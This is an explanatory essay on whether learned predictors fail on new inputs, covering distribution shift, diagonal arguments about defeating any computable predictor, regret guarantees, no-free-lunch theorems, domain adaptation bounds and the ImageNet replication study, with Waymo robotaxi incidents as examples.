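# Can new inputs reliably defeat a system that predicts from past data?

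## What counts as a new input, and what would defeat mean?

Machine learning builds rules from past examples. To make a rule for recognising cyclists, a fitting procedure adjusts a model, which is a formula with many free numbers, until its answers agree with a large collection of labelled pictures, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. Spam filters, medical tests, language models and robotaxis all rely on rules of this kind, and all of them depend on the future resembling the past in some respect. Whether every sufficiently new input will break them depends on what "new" and "break" mean, and people use both words loosely.

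Driving shows how loosely the terms "new input" and "defeat" can be applied. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two safety recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and that they needed to respond better to officers directing traffic by hand. California had already barred the cars from its freeways. But traffic cones are familiar objects, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. One could call this a defeat by a new input, or a familiar object in an awkward arrangement that led to trouble with a regulator.

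### What fitting guarantees

A fitting procedure takes pairs of an input x and a correct answer y. For a pedestrian detector, x is a camera image and y is "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A loss function scores each wrong answer, and the procedure looks for the rule with the lowest average loss over its n examples. The builder wants a low average loss over all the cases that the source of those examples could produce, not just the n examples. This source is a probability distribution called the training distribution, and its support is the set of inputs it can produce.

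The two averages can differ because the procedure picks its rule after seeing the examples. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

Statisticians can put a limit on the luck. Take a loss between 0 and 1. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the sample average falls short of the true average by more than t: it is at most exp(−2nt²). With M candidate rules, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

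true average loss ≤ average loss on the sample + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.022. A million examples reduce it to 0.002. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a refinement that weights each rule by its prior plausibility instead of counting all rules equally. This matters for large neural networks, where simply counting parameters often gives a bound too loose to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also discusses this problem.

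All these bounds require the new cases to be independent draws from the distribution that produced the examples. More data narrows the margin for such cases, but the formula doesn't apply to cases from anywhere else. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify this condition "even in principle". They derive bounds without probability, in which the margin depends on how close the new data lie to the old. This seems more candid, though a user still has to find out how close future data will be.

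### Two models that agree until they leave the data

Suppose a car's planner must predict the car's braking distance, and that on a dry road the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The true distance from a speed of v metres per second is then v²/10 metres. Test drives at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 m/s (about 29 to 43 km/h) give 6.4, 8.1, 10.0, 12.1 and 14.4 metres.

The least-squares line for these points is 2v − 9.8. It comes within 20 centimetres of every point, and more drives between 8 and 12 m/s would confirm that it works in that range. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) the line gives 50.2 metres, but the car needs 90 metres to stop. At 4 m/s it gives an impossible braking distance of minus 1.8 metres.

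Another model assumes that distance grows with the square of speed, which leaves one number to fit. The same five points fix that number at 0.1, so the model predicts 90 metres at 30 m/s. This is exactly right, even though 30 m/s is two and a half times the highest speed in the data. The prediction succeeds because the model assumes constant deceleration, which happens to hold. If the brakes overheated in long stops and average deceleration from 30 m/s fell to 4 m/s², the car would need 112.5 metres, and the prediction would be 22.5 metres too short despite the same perfect fit. If the test drives had measurement errors of a few tenths of a metre, nobody could tell from five points which model to prefer.

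Whether a model fails on inputs outside its past data therefore depends on whether the regularity built into it continues there. This is also true of more flexible models. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough neural network can closely approximate any continuous function. But Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the theorem applies to fixed functions on bounded regions and does not show that training will find the right network.

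### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify the differences between training and use by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers, p(x, y), has changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines three kinds.

In covariate shift, how often each input occurs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a vision model that learned from daytime images and then drives at night, when the images look different but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Braking from 30 m/s after tests at 10 m/s is also covariate shift.

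In label shift, by contrast, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, while each kind of thing looks as it did before, p(x|y). This changes the best guess about anything ambiguous. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to come from a cyclist as from a scooter rider. In a city where cyclists make up 5% of the two groups, the chance that the shape is a cyclist is 17%. Where they make up a third, it is 67%. A detector that has learned the first city's proportions will usually guess wrong about such shapes in the second.

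Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the right answer to a given input. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration, stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 metres instead of 10, even though 10 m/s is the most common speed in the data. This is concept shift only because speed is the model's only input. If the model also had a wetness sensor, the same rain would cause covariate shift instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a similar case in traffic-light control, where the same count of waiting vehicles can lead to quite different traffic over the next few minutes once the overall flow has changed.

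An input can also belong to a class the system never saw in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that can answer only "car" or "truck" and is shown a dog. It cannot label the dog correctly, and it may answer "truck" with confidence. Hodge and colleagues count new classes as label shift, although the textbook definition excludes them. *Position* (2026), a paper on predictive uncertainty, cites calls to stop treating "out-of-distribution" as a single phenomenon.

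If the shift can be anything, no learner can cope. The textbook chapter gives the example of a world where the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nothing in the inputs could reveal the change. Every positive result about coping with shift therefore assumes some limit on what can change.

### Four senses of "new"

Shift is a property of a whole distribution. When people say that a particular input is new, they may mean any of four things.

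A new input may be of a kind that is rare in the training data but not absent from it. Suppose 1% of the training images show night and half of the driving will be at night. The standard correction weights each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, so each night image gets a weight of 50 and each day image a weight of about half. The estimates for night driving will be noisy, but they will be based on night images.

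A new input may lie outside the support of the training data, in which case the ratio's denominator is zero and the correction fails. This happens more easily than one might think, because even a few conditions can combine in many ways. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) describes driving conditions by scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), day or night, and the other road users present. The first four factors alone make 48 settings. A training set can include many examples of snow, villages and darkness but none of a snowy village at night. In practice, nobody can draw an exact line between rare and absent inputs. If an event never occurred in 10,000 independent drives, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, accordingly define a corner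 case as one whose probability under the training data is approximately zero. They add that it stops being a corner case once it is added to the data. By this definition, whether an input is new has little to do with whether people find it odd. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier classification listed traffic jams as anomalies, though BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that work only in traffic jams.

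An input may also be outside what the model can represent. A straight line cannot follow a curve, whatever its slope and intercept, and a classifier without a "dog" label cannot answer "dog". Sensors can also limit the model. If black ice and wet asphalt produce the same camera image, no model that uses only the image can tell them apart, however many examples it is trained on.

Finally, an input may count as new because an opponent who has studied the system chose it, as when spammers write messages to get past a filter. This sense concerns how the input came about, so the input itself may be rare, impossible under the training distribution, or ordinary. The statistical guarantee covers the average error, not the error on inputs an opponent selects. If a detector fails on one familiar image in 10,000, its error rate in normal use is 0.01%. Someone who knows which image it is, and can show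 it every time, raises the rate to 100%.

A system can also fail on an input that isn't new in any of these senses. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between a Chinese road sign encountered by a car built for Europe, a European sign too rare in the data for the model to learn, and a sign the model failed to learn because of how its developers trained it. The third case is a training defect on a familiar input, but to an observer it can look the same as the other two.

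### Predicting and acting

A predictor takes observations and returns a forecast, which a driving system then has to act on. Hodge and colleagues describe a sequence of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, in which the deciding part uses a world model to predict possible futures and picks the action with the best predicted future. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A model-based optimiser is a system that searches for the action its model scores highest. Some systems instead learn a policy, a rule from states to actions, without modelling the world.

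The harm a prediction error causes depends on how the system acts. Suppose the car with the straight-line braking model approaches a stationary lorry at 30 m/s. If its planner is designed to save time, the car brakes as late as the model allows, 50.2 metres away, and hits the lorry at about 20 m/s. If the planner instead brakes as soon as the lorry is visible, 200 metres away, the car stops well short of it, even with the same wrong model.

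It also changes where the inputs come from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a world model: let some policy act, record each state, action and next state, and fit the model to the records. The training distribution therefore reflects what that policy tended to do. A planner looking for better actions will query the model about ones the old policy seldom took, so it can generate unfamiliar inputs by itself. It also tends to favour inputs where the model is too optimistic, which is called model exploitation. Other people react as well. The textbook chapter imagines a lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than those in trainers and starts lending by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, so footwear no longer helps predict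 repayment.

Haider and colleagues say there is no common understanding of what "out-of-distribution" means for an agent. They propose using the term only for changes in how the environment responds to actions, and treating sensor noise separately. That is reasonable for detection, but it leaves out cases where the planner chooses an unfamiliar action in an unchanged environment.

For a predictor, defeat can mean a loss above some stated level, or a loss much larger than a rival's. For a system that acts, it has to mean a bad outcome, and either kind of defeat can happen without the other. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met dark traffic signals across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat such signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes request confirmation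 first, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed, some cars held up traffic, and the company paused the service. Waymo had foreseen dark signals and had coped with smaller outages, but this time there were too many dark signals at once.

### Three claims in one question

The question whether new inputs can reliably defeat a system that predicts from past data runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

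The existence claim is that some input, or sequence of inputs, defeats the system. It is the weakest of the three claims, and there are proofs of it for some kinds of predictor. It does not establish how often such an input occurs or how hard it is to find.

According to the typical-case claim, an arbitrary new input usually defeats the system. But there is no neutral way to pick an input from everything that has never happened, so the answer depends on who or what does the picking. A move to another city is one natural test. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a planner that was trained only on data from Boston and then tested on recorded drives in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. In the Holland Village district, its path error rose from 0.61 to 1.32 metres and its collision rate from 0.01% to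 0.51%. A collision rate about fifty times higher would be intolerable on a real road, but the planner still avoided a collision more than 99% of the time, so whether it was defeated depends on the threshold. A difference between training and test data doesn't always hurt this much. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that large driving models can transfer directly to cities close enough to their training distribution, and *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that some things are learnable only when the two distributions differ.

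The repeated-attack claim is that an opponent can find defeating inputs again and again with acceptable effort. This requires an easy search and a weakness that survives repair. It does not require the typical-case claim, since a system that almost never fails by accident can still lose every time to someone who knows its weak spot. If the developer can stop each successful attack from working again by adding it to the data, the opponent has to keep finding new ones. But repairs do not always hold, even when no one is trying to fool the system. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times a few days after a 6 November software update meant to reduce such entries.

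People who argue from novelty often establish one of these claims and then assert another. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that averages over one long history need not match averages over many possible histories. They infer that the data a system meets in use will always include something its training distribution lacked, so good past performance "provides no guarantee as to future performance". Even if all of that is true, it doesn't show that such systems usually fail or are easy to attack. The step from non-ergodicity to unpredictability is also doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, while almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run. The process is non-ergodic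 in wealth, but the odds never change, so anyone who estimates the two multipliers and their frequencies from past rounds can forecast both results correctly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but the question then is how much stable structure a given environment has, which has to be settled one environment at a time.

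## Does every predictor have a sequence that defeats it?

The existence claim has a proof that covers every deterministic predictor a computer can run. In the proof, bits arrive one at a time, each a 0 or a 1, and before each bit the predictor reads the earlier ones and forecasts the next. The bits might record whether it rained each day, or whether the car ahead braked in each second. An opponent with a copy of the predictor's program can then build a defeating sequence:

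1. Run the predictor with no history and output the opposite of its forecast.
2. Run the predictor on the sequence so far and output the opposite of its forecast.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

The predictor gets every bit wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that any list of infinite sequences is incomplete. Cantor changed the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, which gave a sequence missing from the list. A predictor that revises its rule after each error also fails, because it is still a program that turns a history into a forecast, and the opponent's copy makes the same revisions.

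A majority-vote predictor forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| History | Forecast | Opponent's bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence that defeats majority vote is 10101…, which is very regular. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always forecasts the opposite of the last bit gets every bit after the first right. But applying the same three steps to this second predictor produces 11111…, which it gets entirely wrong. Majority vote makes only one error on that sequence.

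Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that every predictor has a sequence that defeats it. Every sequence that a program can print also has some predictor that gets it entirely right, since the predictor can contain the program. A defeating sequence is therefore specific to the predictor it defeats, and it need not look unusual.

The opponent wins by fitting the sequence to the predictor, and the sequence's novelty matters little. The argument gives no reason to expect trouble from an arbitrary sequence. Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 bits, exactly one makes a given deterministic predictor wrong every time. If a fair coin picks the sequence, the chance of 60 or more errors is about 3%.

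### Simple predictors fail on simple sequences

One might hope that only very complicated sequences defeat a good predictor. Legg tests this hope with Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a sequence. For a predictor, K is the length of the shortest program that computes its forecasts. His Lemma 3.3 states that every computable predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong, with

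K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the predictor. The proof takes one line. A program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a short wrapper that runs it and flips its answers.

It follows that a powerful predictor must itself be complex. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. By the lemma, the sequence's complexity is also at most K(predictor) + c, so K(predictor) must be at least about n, which is Legg's Theorem 4.3. For example, a predictor that learns everything million-bit programs can print needs a program of about a million bits itself. Legg also shows that little more than n bits is enough, so such predictors exist.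 But above some value of n, which he estimates is on the order of 1,000, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

The theorem is about learning all sequences up to some complexity. A short program can still learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. For example, "always forecast 0" learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

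Defeating a strong predictor also takes a lot of computation. Legg describes one fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one whose output matches the history. Any sequence that defeats it must therefore exceed the 2ⁿ limit for infinitely many n, whatever program computes it. The predictor is useless in practice, since its 51st forecast takes up to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. But an opponent who uses the diagonal method has to run the predictor once for every bit, however many steps each run takes. Only weak predictors can be defeated without running them, as when someone defeats majority vote by printing 101010…

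### Putnam's objection to Carnap

Philosophers met the diagonal argument earlier, in a dispute over whether people could work out by logic alone how to learn from experience. Rudolf Carnap wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) traces the project in detail. For two possible outcomes, one of Carnap's proposals is Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). On 101010…, the rule's successive probabilities for a 1 are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. It never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, because it uses only the counts of ones and zeros, not their order.

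Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no prediction method can meet two conditions at once. The first is that the method should eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate, meaning that its probability for the correct next bit should rise above one half and stay there. The second is that the method should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. The diagonal argument shows why the conditions conflict. For any computable method, a program can work out at each step which bit the method gives the higher probability, and output the other. The method never picks up the resulting pattern, because its probability for the correct next bit never rises above one half.

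Carnap replied that the first condition is too strong. He wanted to cover only "laws of finite span", where the next bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Putnam's example of a law, that the prime-numbered positions are red, is not of this kind, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. His reply has some force, because a computable predictor can learn every sequence that eventually repeats, and the sequence that defeats such a predictor therefore never settles into a repeating pattern. If the world contained only repeating patterns, the defeating sequence would never turn up by itself. But Carnap's method is then no longer universal, and it rests on an assumption about the world.

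Putnam thought that ordinary scientific practice escaped his argument. Scientists keep proposing hypotheses, and they can always use the first one on the list so far that fits all the data. This procedure will settle on any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, builds on a criticism by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour and points out that the procedure depends on a list that comes from outside it. No program can produce a list of exactly the computable hypotheses, so if the list is part of the method, the method is either not computable or can be defeated in the same way. If Putnam may instead take the list as given, so may Carnap, by giving a prior probability to each hypothesis on it.

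### Solomonoff's way round

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that seems to fully meet Putnam's first condition, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. The predictor is based on a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, running an endless series of coin tosses as its program. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so sequences with short programs are more probable. The forecast for the next bit is the probability of the sequence extended by that bit, divided by the probability of the sequence so far. These forecasts converge to the right answer on every sequence that a program can print.

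But nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test identifies them. One can still approximate each probability from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have printed the sequence so far. Levin's class of "semi-computable" measures contains every measure that one can approximate this way. It includes a universal member, which gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. The diagonal argument seems to fail here because it needs a definite value to flip, and an approximation from below may not provide one.

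Sterkenburg objects that a predictor has to output the ratio, which is not semi-computable. Its numerator and denominator both rise as the calculation goes on, so the ratio can go up or down. He confirms this with a version of Putnam's construction. If a program could approximate the forecasts from below, it could output 1s until it verified that the predictor's probability for another 1 had passed one half, which must happen because the predictor succeeds on the sequence of all 1s. It could then output a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give a probability below one half to each of its infinitely many 0s. That contradicts the predictor's success on every computable sequence.

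A still looser requirement would admit any predictor whose forecasts a program approaches in the limit, from either side. This wider class includes Solomonoff's predictor, but a program can approach a sequence that defeats that predictor in the same way. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every further level of the standard hierarchy of computability.

Supporters can still treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal to approximate, and Solomonoff called it a "gold standard". But anyone who wants a forecast must stop the approximation at some point, and if a program decides when, the result is a computable predictor, which some sequence defeats. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal computer, so the advice to approximate it rules out very little. The objection seems decisive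 against the claim to universality, but it leaves open whether preferring short programs is likely to work well in the environments people face.

### Guarantees that hold on every sequence

A predictor can still have a guarantee that holds on every sequence, even one an opponent designed against it, if the guarantee compares the predictor with rivals. The measure is regret, the predictor's total loss minus a rival's.

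A Bayesian mixture combines a pool of predictors that each give probabilities. Predictor i has a starting weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the weighted sum of the pool's probabilities for it, so it is at least w(i) times predictor i's probability. Under log loss, a predictor's total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the sequence that occurred. Taking logarithms therefore gives

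mixture's loss − predictor i's loss ≤ −log w(i)

With 1,000 equally weighted predictors and logarithms to base 2, the mixture's total regret is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence is. A forecaster who gives each outcome a 50% chance loses 1 bit per step, so not knowing in advance which predictor is best adds at most about as much loss as ten such forecasts.

This is compatible with the diagonal argument, and combining the two gives a stronger result. Suppose an opponent always outputs the bit that the mixture considers less likely. The mixture then loses at least 1 bit per step, or 10,000 bits over 10,000 steps. Since its regret is at most 10 bits, each of the 1,000 predictors must have lost at least 9,990 bits. To defeat the mixture, the opponent therefore has to find a sequence on which every predictor does hardly better than coin tosses.

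Guarantees are harder to get when the predictor must commit to a 0 or a 1 and only errors count. Over 10,000 steps, an opponent can make a deterministic predictor wrong every time. But if one "expert" always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 1, one of them is right at least 5,000 times. The solution is to randomise. *MetaCURL* (2024) describes the standard method, called "exponentially weighted average" or "Hedge", which gives each expert a weight and multiplies it by e^(−η × loss) after every step, where η is a learning rate. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes the randomised version, in which the predictor follows one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

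For N experts and T steps, the expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln N)/η + Tη/8. The first term is the cost of learning too slowly and the second the cost of reacting too strongly to recent errors. The choice η = √(8 ln N / T) balances them and gives

expected excess errors ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

a theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates. With T = 10,000 and N = 10, η is about 0.043, so each error cuts an expert's weight by about 4%, and the excess is at most about 107 errors. If the best expert makes 1,000 errors, the predictor expects at most 1,107. The excess grows only with the square root of T, so over a million steps it is at most about 1,073 errors, or a tenth of a percentage point.

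An opponent can still limit the accuracy of a randomised predictor. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The predictor wins if the sides match, and the opponent wins if they differ. If the predictor forecasts 1 with probability 70%, an opponent who knows this can output 0 and hold it to 30% accuracy. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, it is right half the time on average, and no opponent can lower that without seeing the toss first. Legg points out that an opponent who can estimate the probabilities can keep any randomised predictor from doing noticeably better than half.

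A predictor that only tosses coins learns nothing from past data, but Hedge learns while keeping nearly the same protection. If one of its ten experts always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, at least one of the two makes at most 5,000 errors in 10,000 steps, so Hedge's expected number of errors is at most 5,107 on any sequence. If one of the other eight experts predicts well, Hedge does nearly as well as that expert.

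However, low regret does not mean few errors if every expert predicts badly. If the best of the ten makes 4,900 errors, the bound allows 5,007, which is no better than tossing a coin. Similarly, if ten models of braking distance all come from tests on dry roads, a mixture of them will do almost as well on a wet road as the least bad model, but the car may still crash. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, note that this limits all such results, because the forecasts are only as good as the baseline, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline fits the data.

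Examples from work on defensive forecasting show that whether a predictor is defeated can depend on how it is scored. The method chooses each forecast to offset past errors, and its guarantees hold even if the opponent sees the forecast before picking the outcome. In the simplest case, the score is the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome, and the method repeats the last bit, starting with 0. After T steps, the gap is at most 1/T. On 101010…, this forecaster is wrong at every step, yet the gap is zero after any even number of steps.

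Calibration is a more demanding score. It requires that rain fall on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. An opponent can ruin any deterministic forecaster's calibration by making it dry whenever the forecast is above 50% and wet otherwise. Perdomo and Recht describe a remedy that rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid, so that 89% sometimes becomes 85% and sometimes 90%. If the opponent can't foresee the rounding and the grid gets finer as the number of steps grows, the calibration error shrinks over time whatever the opponent does.

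### What the opponent needs

To use the diagonal method, an opponent must simulate the predictor, which requires the predictor's program, all its learned parameters, everything it has observed, and enough computing power to finish before the next bit is due. Without the program, an opponent can try to learn how a system behaves by playing against it many times, as researchers have done with Go programs, but the proof no longer guarantees success.

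The opponent must also be able to make either outcome happen at every step. A trader with enough money might sometimes move a price against a known forecasting program, but nobody can make the weather go against a forecast.

In many tasks an opponent controls the input but not the right answer. Someone trying to fool an image classifier, for example, can choose the picture but not its correct label. The opponent has to search for an input on which the classifier errs, and the diagonal argument does not show that one exists. A program that adds whole numbers correctly has no defeating input, however long the numbers are. Experiments are needed to find out whether image classifiers and driving systems have such inputs, and how easily people can find them.

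When the opponent has both powers, repairing the predictor doesn't prevent defeat. Suppose the developer of the majority-vote predictor adds a check for alternating bits. The repaired predictor is just another program, so the opponent can run the same three steps on it to get a new defeating sequence. The repeated-attack claim holds in this setting as long as the predictor stays deterministic and the opponent can get each new version. A developer can remove the guarantee of total defeat by keeping the program secret or randomising, which is far easier than trying to learn every possible sequence.

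### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to support a much broader claim, that no way of learning is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so averaged over all eight histories it is wrong half the time.

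David Wolpert, who proved the best-known No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this reasoning, choosing the model that does best on held-out data is no more formally justified than choosing the one that does worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that when two scientists pick algorithms in different ways, there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

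The result depends almost entirely on the average giving every history the same probability. If all eight histories are equally likely, each day's oatmeal is a fair coin toss, independent of the days before, so there is nothing to learn. Rao and colleagues made this objection in 1995. Wolpert answered that the true distribution might just as well favour one algorithm as another, and that anyone who claims an advantage must show that the distribution favours theirs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the uniform distribution, and that he has not done so. They seem to be right, because the uniform distribution is one assumption among many and describes roads, weather and language poorly.

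A weaker result holds without the uniform distribution. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the learner sees labelled examples of at most half of the possible inputs. Its expected error rate is then above one quarter on some task that another learner performs without error. As in the diagonal result, the task that defeats the learner depends on the learner, and another learner succeeds on it. A related theorem limits the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

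Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every such learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and that this is no reason to distrust learning. Many standard algorithms take a model as an explicit input alongside the data, and theory can show that they do about as well as that model allows. In the braking example, the least-squares method fitted both the straight line and the quadratic curve as well as each allowed. Whether a car relying on the prediction would stop in time from 30 m/s depended only on which curve was chosen.

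## How much accuracy do learned models lose when conditions change?

Conditions usually change without anyone trying to make the model fail. For example, a hospital changes the stain on its tissue slides, or an ecologist puts up a camera in a different forest. Changes like these therefore test the typical-case claim.

### What theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the damage. They consider a yes-or-no classifier that learns from a source distribution and then works on a target distribution. Leaving sampling error aside,

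error on target ≤ error on source + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers that the training procedure could have chosen disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all such pairs of classifiers. λ is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, which is the one that makes this sum smallest.

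Suppose a tumour detector errs on 5% of slides from its old hospital, half the divergence to a new hospital is 0.20, and the best joint classifier errs on 1% of slides at each, so λ is 0.02. At the old hospital, the detector and the best joint classifier disagree on at most 6% of slides, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Adding the 0.20 means they disagree on at most 26% at the new hospital. The best joint classifier is wrong on 1% of slides there, so the detector's error is at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27, or 27%, and may be much lower.

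A developer can estimate the divergence without any diagnoses from the new hospital by training another classifier to tell the two hospitals' slides apart, but this takes a lot of slides. For linear classifiers with nine features, the theorem's allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is 0.57 with 10,000 slides from each hospital, which makes the bound useless. With a million slides from each, the allowance is 0.07.

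λ cannot be calculated from unlabelled slides, however many there are, because it includes an error rate at the new hospital, which can't be measured without the right answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do without λ. A version of its example has 200 numbered points on a line. The learner gets labelled examples at the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always 0, and must predict the answers at the even-numbered points. It may use any rule that answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The odd and even points alternate, so half the divergence is only 0.01. But the data fit two possibilities: the answers at the even points could all be 0 or all be 1. Whatever rule the learner picks, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

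The covariate shift assumption, that the right answer to each input stays the same, does not help here because no input occurs in both sets. A small λ is also not enough if the divergence is large. When λ and the divergence are both small, ordinary training works.

Reweighting the training data towards the new inputs can also increase the error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two tasks with the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled new inputs. Reweighting cuts the error on the new inputs from 100% to almost nothing in one task, but raises it from almost nothing to 100% in the other, where the right answers have changed. Researchers therefore cannot work out from the theory how much accuracy a model will lose in practice, and have had to measure it.

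### New photographs of familiar objects

For years the standard test of image classifiers was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. They used the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the same labelling task. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points.

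Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that the drop didn't come from developers tuning their models on the old test set for almost a decade. That tuning should have made the newest models lose the most. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new photographs was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old photographs came with a little more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

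Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained how the harder photographs got into the new set. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on the share of workers who accepted each label, but they estimated this share from only about ten workers per photograph. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins seem to be two-headed, but about half their later tosses will land tails. Similarly, some ambiguous photographs got into the new set because the few workers who saw them happened to accept the label. With 40 workers per photograph, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point loss in accuracy remained unexplained.

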